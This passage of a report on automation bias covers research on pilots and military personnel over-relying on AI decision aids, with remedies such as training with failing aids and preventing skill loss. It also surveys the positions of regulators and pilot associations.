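Some forms of accountability could increase automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that some organisations require staff to write a lengthy justification when they reject a system's recommendation. Suppose an airline asks for a written report whenever a captain overrules the tablet, but not when she follows it. A tired captain then has a reason to follow doubtful advice, because agreeing saves her an hour of paperwork and gives her some protection if the decision turns out badly. Asking for the reasons behind a sample of decisions, including those that followed the tablet, would remove that incentive.

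### Practice with an aid that fails

Training can tell pilots that an aid makes errors or let them see it make one. In process-control experiments by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants trained with an aid that sometimes failed. Kupfer and colleagues report that people who had experienced such errors later checked the aid more and relied on it less.

The idea fits the attentional account of automation bias, in which operators learn from a run of successes that they can skip their checks. They would learn the same thing from a training course in which the aid is always right. Planted failures interrupt this learning before the flight, so they take no time from a crew in an emergency.

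Relying less on an aid is an improvement only if people were relying on it too much, so trainers would also need to measure how often people still accept correct advice.

The failures also need to resemble those the aid is likely to have in service. A pilot who has seen the tablet display a wrong runway length learns to check runway lengths, which would not have helped at Hanover, where everything on the screen was correct. Trainers may not know in advance how a learned model will fail. They could have pilots practise on cases in which it has already gone wrong, but this would prepare them best for errors that engineers have already found and may have corrected.

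### Losing the skill to check

All these remedies depend on the operator being able to recognise wrong advice when she checks for it. That ability may fade if an aid usually does the work. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, studied this problem with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. His team varied the level of automation, sometimes switching it all off, and made instruments such as the airspeed indicator and altimeter fail. Every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight.

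The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble keeping track in their heads of where they were and where to go next. They usually noticed when an instrument looked wrong, but were worse at working out why. Casner compares hand-flying to riding a bicycle, which people seldom forget, whereas reasoning about a failure takes deliberate thought and needs practice.

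A pilot also needs these skills to check an AI aid. To reject a wrong diagnosis of an engine problem, she has to notice that something doesn't fit, think of other possible causes and find a reading that distinguishes between them. If Casner is right, long use of automation leaves the first skill largely intact but weakens the other two. She may then sense that the advice is wrong and still follow it because she has no better diagnosis.

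The experiment does not prove that automation caused the weakness, because it tested pilots at only one point in their careers and could not show that they had once been better. Casner said that pilots are not really taught how to plan an investigation of a fault, which suggests that some of them never had the skill. His team linked skill loss to how actively pilots supervise the automation, so two pilots with the same equipment might keep very different levels of skill.

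Jovchevski and colleagues describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Operators who seldom practise their own judgment come to trust it less, so they defer to the system more often and practise even less. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, but if it is right, a remedy that works in a pilot's first year with an aid might not work in her tenth.

Casner's team recommended extra practice in flight or in simulators, and active monitoring of the automation on long flights. Some airlines already encourage pilots to switch the automation off occasionally. To remain able to check an AI aid, pilots would need to practise making decisions as well as flying by hand, for example by choosing a diversion airport from the raw data and then comparing their choice with the tablet's recommendation. The experiment did not test whether any of these measures restores the skill.

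### What regulators and pilots ask for

European guidance is still in development. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover human factors, ethics and AI assurance, and that a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply them to particular areas of aviation. According to slides published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, EASA includes the risk of de-skilling in its guidance and tells organisations to adapt their training to AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes its approach as human-centred and risk-based.

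Casner's study gives some support to the concern about de-skilling, and the experiments with failing aids give some support to the demand for training. But neither shows how much practice pilots need or how often they should repeat it. A regulator could require an airline to have a training programme long before anyone knew whether it worked.

In their joint position paper *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (December 2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) insist that humans must keep full control. According to de Vos's *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (2026), they want AI to offer options rather than directives, to be explainable and to let pilots override it at any time. They also want training to preserve critical thinking and decision-making under stress.

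The icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder supports the demand for options rather than directives, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong information about where the ice was. But offering options is not enough. The diversion tablet suggested up to three airports and left the choice to the pilot, but six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic. Whether a pilot has thought about the problem before the options appear seems to matter more.

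The right to override an aid does little for a pilot who doesn't know that the aid is wrong. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in Mosier's simulator were free to leave it running. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists the pilot's final authority as a safeguard for its cockpit adviser, which uses the language model GPT-4o and passages from aircraft manuals. Three professional pilots tried the adviser in two simulated emergencies, a suspected fuel leak and a hydraulic failure during an approach. Those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster. The researchers did not test whether pilots would catch wrong advice, although the pilots did notice that the system needed more information about runways and closure notices.

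The evidence that explainability reduces overreliance is weaker, because explanations sometimes make wrong advice more convincing. Explainability may still be worth requiring for other reasons, such as helping investigators reconstruct an accident. The associations also ask for "calibrated trust", which is a goal that confidence displays and training might help achieve rather than a measure an airline could adopt.

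*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. The declaration calls for personnel to understand what their AI systems can and cannot do, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A provisional text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

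The declaration's demand is the closest to a remedy that researchers have tested. Students who learned about automation bias performed better, and West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though their training may not be the reason. But the pilots in the diversion study had also been told what their tablet left out, minutes before they needed to know it. Knowing a system's limits seems to help most when operators have practised looking for what the system misses.

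The UN text leaves the choice of measures to each country. To detect automation bias, a military could occasionally insert test cases with known answers into exercises and compare reviewers who see the AI's recommendation with reviewers who do not.
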